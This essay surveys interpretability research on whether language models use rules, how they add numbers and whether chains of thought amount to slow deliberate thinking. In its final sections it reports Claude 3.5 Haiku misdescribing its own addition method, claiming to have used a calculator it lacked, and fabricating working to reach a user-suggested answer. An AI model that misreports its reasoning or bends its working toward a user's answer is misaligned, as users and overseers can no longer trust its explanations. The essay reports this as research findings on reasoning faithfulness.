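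But the rule relies on similarity and adjacency, which Sloman assigned to the associative system. The match between query and key measures similarity, and the head links A to B because they appeared next to each other. An induction head is therefore associative in what it links, but rule-based in that it works the same way whatever the tokens are. It also needs exact matches between tokens, so it can't use the pattern shared by "plim dorf plim" and "wug zat wug", which have no tokens in common. (Related heads copy a word's meaning instead of the exact token.)

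### Variables in a large language model

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for a mechanism that can use such patterns. They gave Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, two complete sequences and one unfinished one, such as "iac ilege iac", "ptest yi ptest" and "ks ixe". The pattern here is ABA, so the answer is "ks". Other prompts used the pattern ABB. The model solved 95 percent of the problems. Psychologists had used the same kind of task to argue that seven-month-old infants learn abstract rules.

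Yang and colleagues found three kinds of attention heads. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* at the last item of each complete sequence attend to the earlier item that matches it. They mostly pass on the match's position rather than its token, which labels the item as an A or a B. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* at the end of the prompt attend to those labelled items and predict which variable comes next. In later layers, *retrieval heads* find the token that fills this variable in the unfinished sequence and copy it.

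The main causal test used pairs of prompts with different patterns but the same answer. The partner of the prompt above was "ilege iac iac", "yi ptest ptest" and "ixe ks", which follows the pattern ABB and also has the answer "ks". The researchers copied a head's activity from this prompt into the model's run on the ABA prompt. If the head carried only tokens, the answer should have stayed the same. If it carried the variable, the model should have shifted towards "ixe", which would complete the ABA prompt under an ABB pattern but is wrong for both original prompts. A small set of heads had this effect, at the predicted positions and in the predicted order of layers. To find the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the pattern and swapped the tokens.

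Ablation supported the same conclusion. When Yang and colleagues disabled the highest-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, had that effect only when almost all of the model's roughly 5,000 heads were disabled. The symbolic induction heads also differed from ordinary induction heads, as scores for the two roles had a correlation of only 0.11 across heads.

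The team repeated the search in 12 other open models. Every model that did well on the task had all three kinds of heads. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and showed no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads. Modern language models pass the test for operating on variables, at least on this task.

### How a network learns to bind variables

A retrieval head can find the right token only if the model keeps track of which token each variable currently holds. Keeping track of this is called variable binding, and classical computers do it by storing each value at an address in memory. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer from scratch to do it. The network read 17-line programs with lines such as "k = 2", "j = k" and "w = j", mixed with irrelevant assignments, and had to give the value of one variable.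 If the last line asked for w, the answer was 2.

At first the network learned only that the answer is a digit, and got about 12 percent right. It then learned to favour the number on the first or second line, which raised accuracy to 56 percent because long chains of assignments tended to start there. Much later in training, accuracy rose above 99 percent for chains of up to four assignments.

To trace the mechanism, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain and copied activations from the run on the altered program into the run on the original. The number moved along the chain from one assignment to the next in layers 6 to 9, and the last layers carried it to the answer. The network also stored numbers and variable names in separate parts of the residual stream. Swapping only the part for numbers changed the answer as predicted 92 percent of the time, and swapping only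 the part for names did so 87 percent of the time.

The network kept the shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, the earliest layers still sent it directly to the final position, and the general mechanism overrode this only when necessary. A network that has learned a rule may therefore still use a cruder method on many inputs, so correct answers alone don't show whether it used the rule.

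Similar structure may exist in ordinary language models. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) examined layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 1,000 random programs, and found that occurrences of the same variable clustered regardless of the surrounding code. But the analysis used the 30 dimensions that best predicted the variable's name, so some clustering was to be expected. The study also did not test whether altering the clusters changed the model's output, so it does not show that the model uses them.

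### The same network, with or without a rule

Whether a network works on variables depends heavily on its training data. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. They then replaced the average vector for one pattern with that for the other in a network's internal representation of the third token, and counted how often the answer switched to the one required by the other pattern. A high switch rate means the network represents the roles A and B separately from the tokens that fill them.

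One experiment restricted tokens during training, so that some could appear only as A and others only as B. With no restricted tokens, the flip rate was 98 percent. When all tokens were restricted, it was near zero, yet the networks still answered ordinary test prompts almost perfectly. Their answers fitted the rule, but the networks could produce them by learning which tokens go with which role. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed when the roles were reversed, which revealed that they relied on this method, but networks with much larger vocabularies handled the reversal.

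More varied training had the opposite effect. The flip rate rose from near zero with 200 training examples to 100 percent with 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the rate was 5 percent with two training patterns and 95 percent with ten. Some networks that began with a cruder solution also switched if training continued long after they had mastered the task. The design of the network mattered much less. Even a plain multilayer perceptron, which has no attention, reached a flip rate of 100 percent in every run.

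These results partly support both sides of the systematicity debate. Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that a network's design doesn't guarantee operations on variables, because the same design can learn with or without them. But a network can learn those operations without being built as a symbol system. Li and Webb's transformers developed only part of the mechanism found in large models. They had symbol abstraction heads but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads, and instead applied the pattern by rotating vectors in the residual stream.

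The evidence that models consult a stored rule is weaker. In the flip experiments, changing one vector changes which pattern the network applies, much as the test requires. But the vector may only switch the network between two fixed operations, one for ABA and one for ABB. A stored rule in the strong sense would also guide other tasks, such as judging whether a finished sequence is correct. A model that writes a rule into its chain of thought and reads it back comes closer to Smolensky's rule interpreter, if the written rule guides what follows.

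### How symbolic are the symbols?

The operations in large models also remain sensitive to content. Yang and colleagues found that the outputs of the symbol abstraction heads were similar mainly when they stood for the same variable, but were somewhat more similar when the token was also the same. Pure symbols would not vary with the token. A decoder trained to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was more than 98 percent accurate on completely different tokens, so part of each output is abstract. But this result shows only that the abstract information is present, and later layers may also use the information about the token.

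The mechanism also varied with the task, although the same three stages appeared in letter-string puzzles and in verbal analogies based on synonyms or antonyms. Heads played similar roles in the abstract patterns and the letter strings, but for verbal analogies the correlations between heads' scores were low or negative. A single all-purpose rule system would reuse the same heads more consistently. It is similarly unclear whether a model adds numbers by a general procedure or by many special-purpose tricks.

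Yang and colleagues suggest that approximate symbols might explain the content effect in language models, and perhaps in people. If a variable's representation always carries some trace of what fills it, a believable conclusion could affect a judgment of validity without any separate associative system. This would fit Smolensky's view that rules describe a network only approximately. Researchers could test the idea by removing the trace of the token from the heads' outputs and checking whether content still affects the answers.

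On this reading, "associative" and "rule-based" describe the degree to which an operation depends on the content it processes, not two separate sets of components. The same attention head can use similarity to find a match, pass on a variable and still carry a trace of the token.

### Are language models the intuitive half of a mind?

The cognitive scientist Ron Sun takes the older view in *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture* (2024). He argues that language models correspond to the implicit half of the human mind, which includes intuition and instinct, and that explicit thought also needs a symbolic system. He proposes combining language models with symbolic systems in Clarion, his computer model of the mind, where each subsystem has a neural-network level and a symbolic level.

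Sun bases his argument on traits that intuition and language models share. Both are associative, rely on statistical patterns and similarity, work without consciousness or step-by-step executive control, often fail to follow rules rigorously, and learn from extensive experience. He also cites similarities in behaviour, including the content effect. In one study, a language model correctly predicted what someone with a false belief would do 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 82.7 percent for people.

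Sun regards the traits he assigns to language models as self-evident, but experiments on attention heads have since made "associative" a disputed description. Similar behaviour does not settle the matter either. Sun argues that a system with a broad enough range of intuitive behaviour very probably has intuition itself, yet Li and Webb's networks answered ordinary prompts equally well with and without separate representations of the roles. Sun's evidence that models cannot reason rigorously comes mostly from models of 2021 to 2023, and models have since become much better at logic and mathematics. He also allowed that larger models might one day handle all symbolic processing.

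A defender of Sun's view could answer that symbolic heads are compatible with it. Sun accepts that human intuition can process symbols to some extent, since fluent speech requires it and is largely unconscious. But then operating on variables no longer distinguishes explicit from implicit thought, and the comparison has to rest on consciousness and executive control. Sun would add a symbolic system even to a language model that could do everything such a system does, partly because people could inspect and control the symbolic system more easily. This gives engineers a reason to build one, but it doesn't show that language models lack rules.

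## Does a model add numbers by an algorithm or by heuristics?

Language models seem to add small numbers by computing several partial results in parallel and combining them. Researchers disagree about whether this is an algorithm (a fixed procedure that works for any numbers) or only a large collection of heuristics (rough rules that each cover some cases). Addition is a good test because the rule is exact and researchers can check all 10,000 problems with two numbers from 0 to 99.

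### How Claude 3.5 Haiku gets 95

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic used attribution graphs to follow Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed "36+59=" with 95. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. Another path handles the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "6 plus 9" feature, which favours answers ending in 5. These two paths produce 95, with some contribution from a third path of intermediate precision. The researchers did not find the schoolbook method of carrying a 1 into the tens column.

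This method doesn't need carrying. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate less than 5 away from the true sum is enough to identify it. For example, an estimate of 92 is closer to 95 than to 85 or 105.

The "6 plus 9" feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table. The model needs such entries as an intermediate step because no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. Before the nonlinearity, a feature's input is one contribution from the first number plus another from the second. Its inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 therefore have the same total as its inputs for 1+3 and 2+4. If the feature is active for both problems in the first pair, it must also be active for at least one in the second, where the sums are 4 and 6.

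Interventions confirmed that the paths are largely separate. Suppressing the feature for numbers ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate intact, and the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for numbers ending in 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. The graph therefore predicts which part of the answer will change better than it predicts the new digit.

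The "6 plus 9" feature is also active in texts that contain no plus sign. In one, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with one for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year to 1998. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. If the model had only memorised whole sums, we would not expect it to use the same feature in these different cases.

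The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step, as when it completes "(4 + 5) * 3" with 27. The features for 4 + 5 directly favour the answer 9, but they also activate features that use the 9 to reach 27 when other features indicate that a multiplication follows.

When asked how it got 95, Claude said that it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the graph for that conversation showed the same paths as before, with no such procedure. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from human explanations in its training data, separately from learning to add. Evans and Stanovich treat people's ability to explain a correct answer as a sign of Type 2 processing, but a model's fluent explanation is much weaker evidence of it.

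### A bag of heuristics

The Anthropic findings resemble an earlier account by Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four open models, mainly Llama 3 8B. To find the circuit, they used activation patching, replacing the activations of one attention head or MLP at a time with those from an unrelated problem. They found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the final position, where MLPs in the middle and late layers produce the answer.

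When the team then ablated everything outside the circuit, the models kept 96 percent of their performance, measured by the score of the correct answer relative to that of the highest-scoring token. Only about 200 neurons in each of these MLPs, or 1.5 percent, were needed for good performance.

Many of these neurons responded to simple numerical patterns. For "226 − 68", one active neuron favours answers between 150 and 180, which include the correct answer, 158. The main types of heuristic respond to:

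- a number or result within some range
- a remainder, such as an even first number
- a pattern of digits
- two identical numbers
- a small set of results, in division.

Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91 percent of the most important neurons to at least one type of heuristic. But the criterion was loose, because a neuron qualified if the problems that activated it most overlapped by more than 60 percent with the problems the heuristic should cover.

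Ablation gave stronger evidence. Disabling all the neurons for one type of heuristic reduced accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, on problems that the heuristic covered. It did less damage on other problems. The models use several heuristics on each problem, and each adds a little to the correct answer's score, so accuracy didn't collapse. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. In versions of one model, Pythia-6.9B, saved during training, they found that the heuristics had accumulated gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier algorithm.

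### Adding angles

An alternative account starts from how models represent numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models of similar size and found that each number's vector lies close to a generalised helix. For a number a, the helix has one coordinate that grows with a and a pair of coordinates for each of several periods T:

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

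Each pair places the number on a circle, like the hand of a clock that returns to its starting point every T steps. In their "Clock" account, the model adds two numbers by adding their angles. On the circle with period 10, each step is 36 degrees, so the number 36 lies at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. Their sum is 540 degrees, one full turn plus 180, which is the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which sum to 342, the position of 95.

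Patching showed that the models use the helix. Inserting only a number's position on it shifted the output almost as much as inserting the actual activations. In GPT-J, an open model from 2021, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two numbers' helices to the final position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the angles. They suspect it uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. They also say the Clock may be only one of several methods the models use, especially since the helix for the sum had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

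### Parallel sums in 28 neurons

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues have since filled part of that gap with *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of Llama 3.1 8B. They found that when the model is asked which month comes six months after August, it adds 8 and 6 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months as a circle and might have moved halfway around it instead. When they copied the relevant activations from this question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. The same mechanism handles weekdays and hours.

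The addition depends heavily on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 percent of that layer's MLP. Disabling them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent, while disabling all the other neurons in the same MLP reduced it only to 86 percent.

The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the sum on its own circle. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by the company where some of the research took place, works through 6 + 8:

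- With period 2, 0 + 0 = 0.
- With period 5, 1 + 3 = 4.
- With period 10, 6 + 8 = 14, which leaves 4.

These results fit 14, but also 4 and 24, so the larger circles are needed to distinguish between them. Neighbouring numbers lie close together on a large circle, and the small circles help to tell them apart. When Feucht and colleagues disabled only the two neurons that track whether the sum is odd or even, probability shifted from the correct answer to its neighbours.

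The evidence is incomplete. The researchers could control the answer through the circles only by enlarging them to ten times their natural size, which suggests that other parts of the network contribute too. They also studied only one model.

The heuristic and Clock accounts may describe much of the same machinery. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 4 is a remainder heuristic in the first account and part of the circle with period 10 in the second. The Anthropic researchers also saw most of their features as compatible with the Clock, though some, such as those for numbers starting with particular digits, are not periodic. The accounts differ more over how the machinery is organised. A bag of heuristics is an unordered collection of independent rules. In Feucht and colleagues' study, however, the neurons within each group jointly produced the right position on their circle, which is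 closer to an algorithm, at least within this layer.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, also argue for more structure than a bag of heuristics. They found separate groups of neurons for the ones, tens and hundreds digits. In one test, they copied the activity of the ones group from 261 + 512 = 773 into a run on 347 + 231 = 578, which changed the answer to 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps changed the answer to an addition problem exactly as predicted 33 to 69 percent of the time, depending on the digit. But the main tests used only problems without carrying, where the columns are independent.

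### Small models that learn to carry

Carrying is the hard part of the schoolbook algorithm, because a carry can run through every column. In 77778 + 22222, the ones add up to 10 and every other column to 9, so the carry from the ones changes every digit to its left. A transformer that writes the answer from left to right has to work out the carries before it writes the first digit.

Small transformers trained only on addition can learn to do it. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, describe an earlier one-layer model that was about 99 percent accurate but failed on long carries such as this one. Their own two-layer models made at most one mistake in a million. These models sort each pair of digits into one of three cases:

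1. The digits add up to 10 or more, so there is a carry.
2. They add up to 9, so there is a carry only if one arrives from the right.
3. They add up to 8 or less, so there is no carry.

The models then combine the cases across columns to find every carry. Seven models with different random starting points and number lengths learned this algorithm. Quirke and colleagues added examples of rare carries to the training data because the longest kind occurs in only 0.002 percent of random five-digit problems.

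Transformers can therefore learn an addition algorithm, but general-purpose models train on very different data. Many also take a number such as 226 as one token, so their input isn't split into the columns that carrying relies on. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models with a separate token for each digit might work differently.

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tested whether Olmo-3-7B, an open general-purpose model, carries digits as it writes out its working. Simple classifiers could predict the carries from the model's activations. If the model uses this information as the schoolbook algorithm does, replacing a carry of 0 with a carry of 1 should change the answer in a predictable way. Copying activations between problems did not produce the predicted answer in any of 64 test pairs. A method that learns which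 part of the activations to swap succeeded in only 12.5 percent of cases with the fully trained model. Dalton cautions that the interventions may have targeted the wrong place. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites earlier reports of attention heads that pass carries along in models of about this size.

### Is a large enough set of heuristics a rule?

An algorithm can contain memorised parts. Quirke and colleagues think their small models look up each pair of digits in a learned table, and a child who adds in columns also relies on memorised sums of single digits. The "6 plus 9" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore doesn't show that the model lacks an algorithm. Whether it has one depends more on how the parts combine, and on whether the combination works for numbers beyond those the model has learned.

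A large enough set of heuristics could correctly answer all 10,000 addition problems with numbers up to 99 and still fail on larger numbers. Combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit works only if the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. That is easy for two-digit numbers, but six-digit numbers require an estimate accurate to a few parts in a million. Carrying works for numbers of any length, provided the model has enough layers or writes out enough steps.

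A rule should also work however a problem is phrased. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same calculations as equations, word problems and Python code, and found a set of important neurons common to all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97 percent of failures in addition and subtraction. This shows that later layers can use the same signals in every format. But the successful run had already done much of the calculation, so the copied activity may largely have supplied the answer.

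Errors on unfamiliar problems can help to identify the method, because each method should fail in its own way.

| Method | Where it should fail | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised sums | Problems that were rare in training, whatever their size | No regular pattern |
| Estimate and last digit | Large numbers | Right last digit, but off by a multiple of ten |
| Adding angles | Where neighbouring positions are hard to distinguish | A nearby number, or one off by a full turn of a circle |
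| Carrying | Long chains of carries | Digits that lack a carry |

Feucht and colleagues saw an error of the third kind. When they copied the sum 14 from the question about August into an addition problem, the model sometimes answered 114, which has the same position as 14 on a circle with period 100.

A wrong answer alone doesn't show that a model lacks an algorithm. The one-layer model that failed on long carries used an algorithm that was missing a step. Llama 3.1 8B often failed on questions such as which month comes twenty months after October. Yet when Feucht and colleagues copied the internal sum from such failures into an addition problem, that sum was correct 63 percent of the time. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum, such as 30 for the October question, into a month.

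### Which path is System 1?

The dual-process labels fit Claude's two paths poorly. Both paths run in parallel within a single forward pass, and neither requires the model to write anything down. In Evans and Stanovich's terms, both look like Type 1 processing, which can include well-practised rules. The exact path retrieves a learned association, so the last digit can be exact without being rule-based, even though it seems rule-based next to the more intuitive-seeming estimate.

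Sloman's parallel-competitive account doesn't fit either, because the two paths supply parts of one answer rather than rival answers. One supplies "about 92" and the other "ends in 5". When the researchers disabled the last-digit path, the model still gave a number of about the right size, but with the wrong last digit.

A single-process account fits better, since both paths use the same kind of feature at different levels of precision. But the example is a weak test of that account, because the problem has no tempting wrong answer and doesn't call for deliberation. Deliberate addition would look more like the method Claude described but did not use, with the model writing out the ones, the carry and the tens before the answer.

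## Is a single forward pass fast thinking and a chain of thought slow thinking?

A chain of thought lets a model carry out more steps in sequence than a single forward pass allows, which is the best reason for comparing the two with slow and fast thinking. But a model can also reason in steps and plan ahead within one pass, and it writes a chain of thought with the same weights it uses for an immediate answer. The comparison therefore captures a difference in the amount of serial computation better than a difference in the kind of processing.

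### Why researchers compare them

Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) give a typical version of the comparison in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*. They describe language models as moving from fast, intuitive System 1 processing towards slower, more deliberate System 2 reasoning, and include chains of thought in that shift.

*Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence* (Riedmiller, 2025) divides the two systems differently, assigning all neural networks to System 1 and symbolic programs to System 2. It quotes a description of language models as a "giant pseudo System 1". In its opening example, an AI assistant adds small numbers correctly but is slightly off on larger ones. A person who makes this mistake can decide to take more time and work the sum out properly. The mathematics of transformers suggests that a chain of thought gives a model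 the same option, at least in principle. If it does, it makes little sense to assign the model to System 1 regardless of whether it writes one.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Theorists model a forward pass as a circuit of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A circuit's depth is the number of operations that must happen one after another. A longer input allows more gates side by side, but the depth stays constant because a transformer has the same number of layers for every input. The problems that constant-depth circuits of this kind can solve with a reasonable number of gates form a class called TC⁰. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results about transformers without a chain of thought place them within this class.

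TC⁰ circuits have constant depth, but their majority gates make counting easy, and they can multiply two long numbers or add up a list of them. They can also compute 77778 + 22222 without working through the carries in sequence. Much of the arithmetic that people do one step at a time can therefore be done in a fixed number of parallel steps, although a trained model may not have learned the parallel method.

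Tracking a ball under shuffled cups is different, because what each swap does to the ball depends on where the earlier swaps have left it. Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under the first. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 3. The ball moves to position 2, then to position 3, then back to position 1. If the first two swaps happen in the opposite order, the ball ends up in position 2 instead. With only two cups, counting the swaps would be enough, because the ball is back where it started after any even number of them, and a circuit can count them all at once.

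*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five objects through arbitrarily long sequences of rearrangements. The proof assumes the standard conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class of problems that circuits of slowly growing depth can solve. In the paper's experiments, small transformers trained without a chain of thought mostly scored about 20 percent on this task, no better than guessing one of five positions. Those that learned to write down the arrangement after each step solved it.

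### How written steps remove the limit

In the cup game, a model can write the ball's position after each swap, such as 2, 3, 1. Each new pass only has to look up the last position and the next swap. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth, since the written result starts again at the first layer. They prove that with T written steps, a transformer can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. At each step, it uses attention to fetch the inputs of one gate, works out the gate's output and writes that as the next token.

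How much this helps depends on how the number of steps grows with the input length, n. The table gives the main results of *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023).

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Any task of tracking a fixed set of states, such as the cup game |
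| Any power of n | Exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time |

Li and colleagues explain that very short chains add little because there are so few possible ones that a circuit can check them all in parallel.

The content of the tokens matters too. If a model reads a row of dots instead of writing useful steps, it can process all the dots at once, and no dot carries a result back to the first layer. This would explain why a model that wrote dots in an earlier experiment did no better than one that answered immediately. Jang and colleagues found that meaningless filler such as spaces and full stops did improve performance, but mainly in their smallest model, where accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose by up to 12 percentage points. Filler lets a model do more computation in parallel, which may help even though it adds no sequential steps.

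Merrill and Sabharwal show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Their construction also needs slightly unusual normalisation and an idealised form of attention, in which each head attends equally to the tokens it selects and ignores the rest.

The limit on a single pass implies that every model fails at some length, but that length may be very large. A model can combine adjacent swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so 1,000 swaps take only ten rounds. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers can track states if their number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Training can find such solutions. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), each layer added to a small transformer roughly doubled the number of successive lookups it could learn to perform.

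Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) therefore use a stricter definition in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. They call a problem inherently serial only if circuits cannot solve it even when their depth grows as a power of the logarithm of the input size. By this definition, the cup game counts as parallel. One of their serial problems is finding the state of a cell many rows down in a grid called Rule 110. Each cell's state depends on three neighbouring cells in the row above, so the rows have to be computed in order. They also hypothesise that mathematical questions are inherently serial, because later steps use the results of earlier ones.

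Their argument assumes that some problems solvable in polynomial time are inherently serial, which theorists widely believe. It also concerns the hardest cases, such as a hard Sudoku that may require a long chain of dependent steps. In an easy Sudoku, many blanks can be filled independently. But Liu and colleagues also cite practical evidence from four mathematics benchmarks, where models did better with longer chains of thought than with a majority vote among several answers that used the same total number of tokens. If only the amount of computation mattered, the vote should have done as well.

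Running a model many times does not always add serial computation. Diffusion models refine noise into an answer over many passes, which looks slow and deliberate. But Liu and colleagues prove that if each pass is limited to TC⁰ and the answer has a fixed size, a well-trained diffusion model can solve only problems in TC⁰, however many passes it makes.

### Reasoning and planning within a pass

A model can use its layers as successive steps even without a chain of thought. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour the answer, Austin. The graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed the Texas features.

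To check whether Haiku used the intermediate step, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar question about Oakland. The model then answered Sacramento. If it had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state features should not have produced the capital of California.

A defender of the mapping could reply that people also get from "Dallas" to "Austin" without much effort, so a short series of steps can still be Type 1. Evans and Stanovich could agree, since they don't define Type 2 processing as serial. But this reply weakens the best argument for the mapping, because if Type 1 processing can be serial, the extra serial steps in a chain of thought don't make it Type 2.

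Haiku can also plan ahead. In one test, the first line of a couplet was about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit "habit". They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the next line ended with the injected word 70 percent of the time.

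Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the method may have missed the plan. The plans they found did not fit neatly into either half of the mapping. Each formed before the model wrote the line and shaped the words over many later passes, but the planned word appeared in the text only at the end of the line. Considering words that might come later also resembles the hypothetical thinking that Evans and Stanovich assign to Type 2, but the features show only that Haiku had candidate words, not that it worked out what would follow from choosing each one.

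### Slow thinking without words

Some models add serial steps without writing them out as text. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes an early example called Coconut, which feeds a model's internal vector back in as the next input instead of first turning it into a token. Looped transformers run the same block of layers repeatedly. Small models of this kind, such as HRM and TRM, can solve Sudokus and find routes through mazes.

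Looping a transformer's layers can have much the same effect as adding more layers. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) cites an experiment in which a shallow looped transformer nearly matched an ordinary one of the same total depth on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. It also cites a model with 3.5 billion parameters that can run more loops after training. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) proves that loops can replace much of a chain of thought, with one written token summarising many internal steps. The number of tokens therefore need not measure how much sequential computation a model has done, though this is still a conjecture for practical reasoning models.

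Suppose a looped model runs its layers a hundred times and then answers "5 cents". This is fast thinking if slow thinking requires writing out steps, but slow thinking if it requires only long serial computation. Such a model fits dual-process theories better than an ordinary transformer in one respect, because it could run more loops on harder questions. But each loop applies the same layers, which is closer to one process running for longer than to two different processes.

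### Do the written steps do the work?

A chain of thought allows more serial computation, but the model may not use it in the way the text suggests. In one of three examples that Lindsey and colleagues give from Haiku, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and the attribution graph showed that it did so by finding the square root of 64, as its written reasoning said. In another, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no sign that it did anything but guess.

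The third example used the same cosine, but the prompt included a final answer of 4 that the user had supposedly worked out by hand. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Haiku worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. When the researchers suggested a different final answer, the model changed its working to reach it. But in the square-root problem, the model kept to the correct result whatever answer they suggested. These examples were selected, and the graphs may miss some of the computation, but the examples show that similar-looking steps can be produced in very different ways.

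A model may still need its chain of thought even if the text misdescribes how it reached the answer. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests this need directly. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any constant-depth circuit can achieve. It then proves that a model's accuracy cannot exceed this ceiling if its finished chain of thought is replaced with text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler or a repetition of the question. In one experiment, the researchers trained four-layer transformers on a task much like the cup game. With their chains of thought, the models solved sequences of every length tested, up to 128 rearrangements. When the researchers erased the chains before the models answered, accuracy fell to chance.

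Nobody knows how well a model can do on ordinary mathematics problems in a single forward pass, so He and colleagues measured the effect of erasing the chain of thought in open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy just as much, but shuffling whole sentences did not lower it.

The order of reasoning may still matter despite the sentence-shuffling result, because the models had already written their steps in order before the researchers shuffled them, and the last pass only had to find the answer in the finished text. Similarly, when the researchers kept only the beginning of a chain, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. The large losses show that the models could not answer these problems in one pass, though some sentences may have contributed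 nothing.

On easier questions, the text often contributes much less. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, on questions that mainly require recall and on harder science questions. On the recall questions, the researchers could read the final answer from the models' activations almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. On the harder ones, the answer emerged more gradually in both. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which introduces errors into chains of thought to see whether they affect what follows, also links the text's causal role to task difficulty.

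Many chains of thought also continue after the answer has stopped changing. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that models often switch from changeable guesses to a stable, confident answer in a single step. Stopping at that step shortened the chains by up to 55 percent with little effect on performance.

Some decisions come before the reasoning that seems to lead to them. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict from a model's activations whether it would use an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning tokens. Steering the activations reversed the decision in 7 to 79 percent of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the chain of thought often justified the new decision instead of resisting it. In these cases, the chain of thought resembles a person's explanation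 of a choice already made rather than the deliberation that led to it.

An early prediction of this kind may be misleading, because a signal in the middle of a chain may reflect the candidate the model is about to write rather than its final answer, as *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out. In the addition problems Dalton studied, when the model was made to answer immediately, its answer usually became stably correct only near the end of its working. Information about an answer can therefore be present long before the model settles on it.

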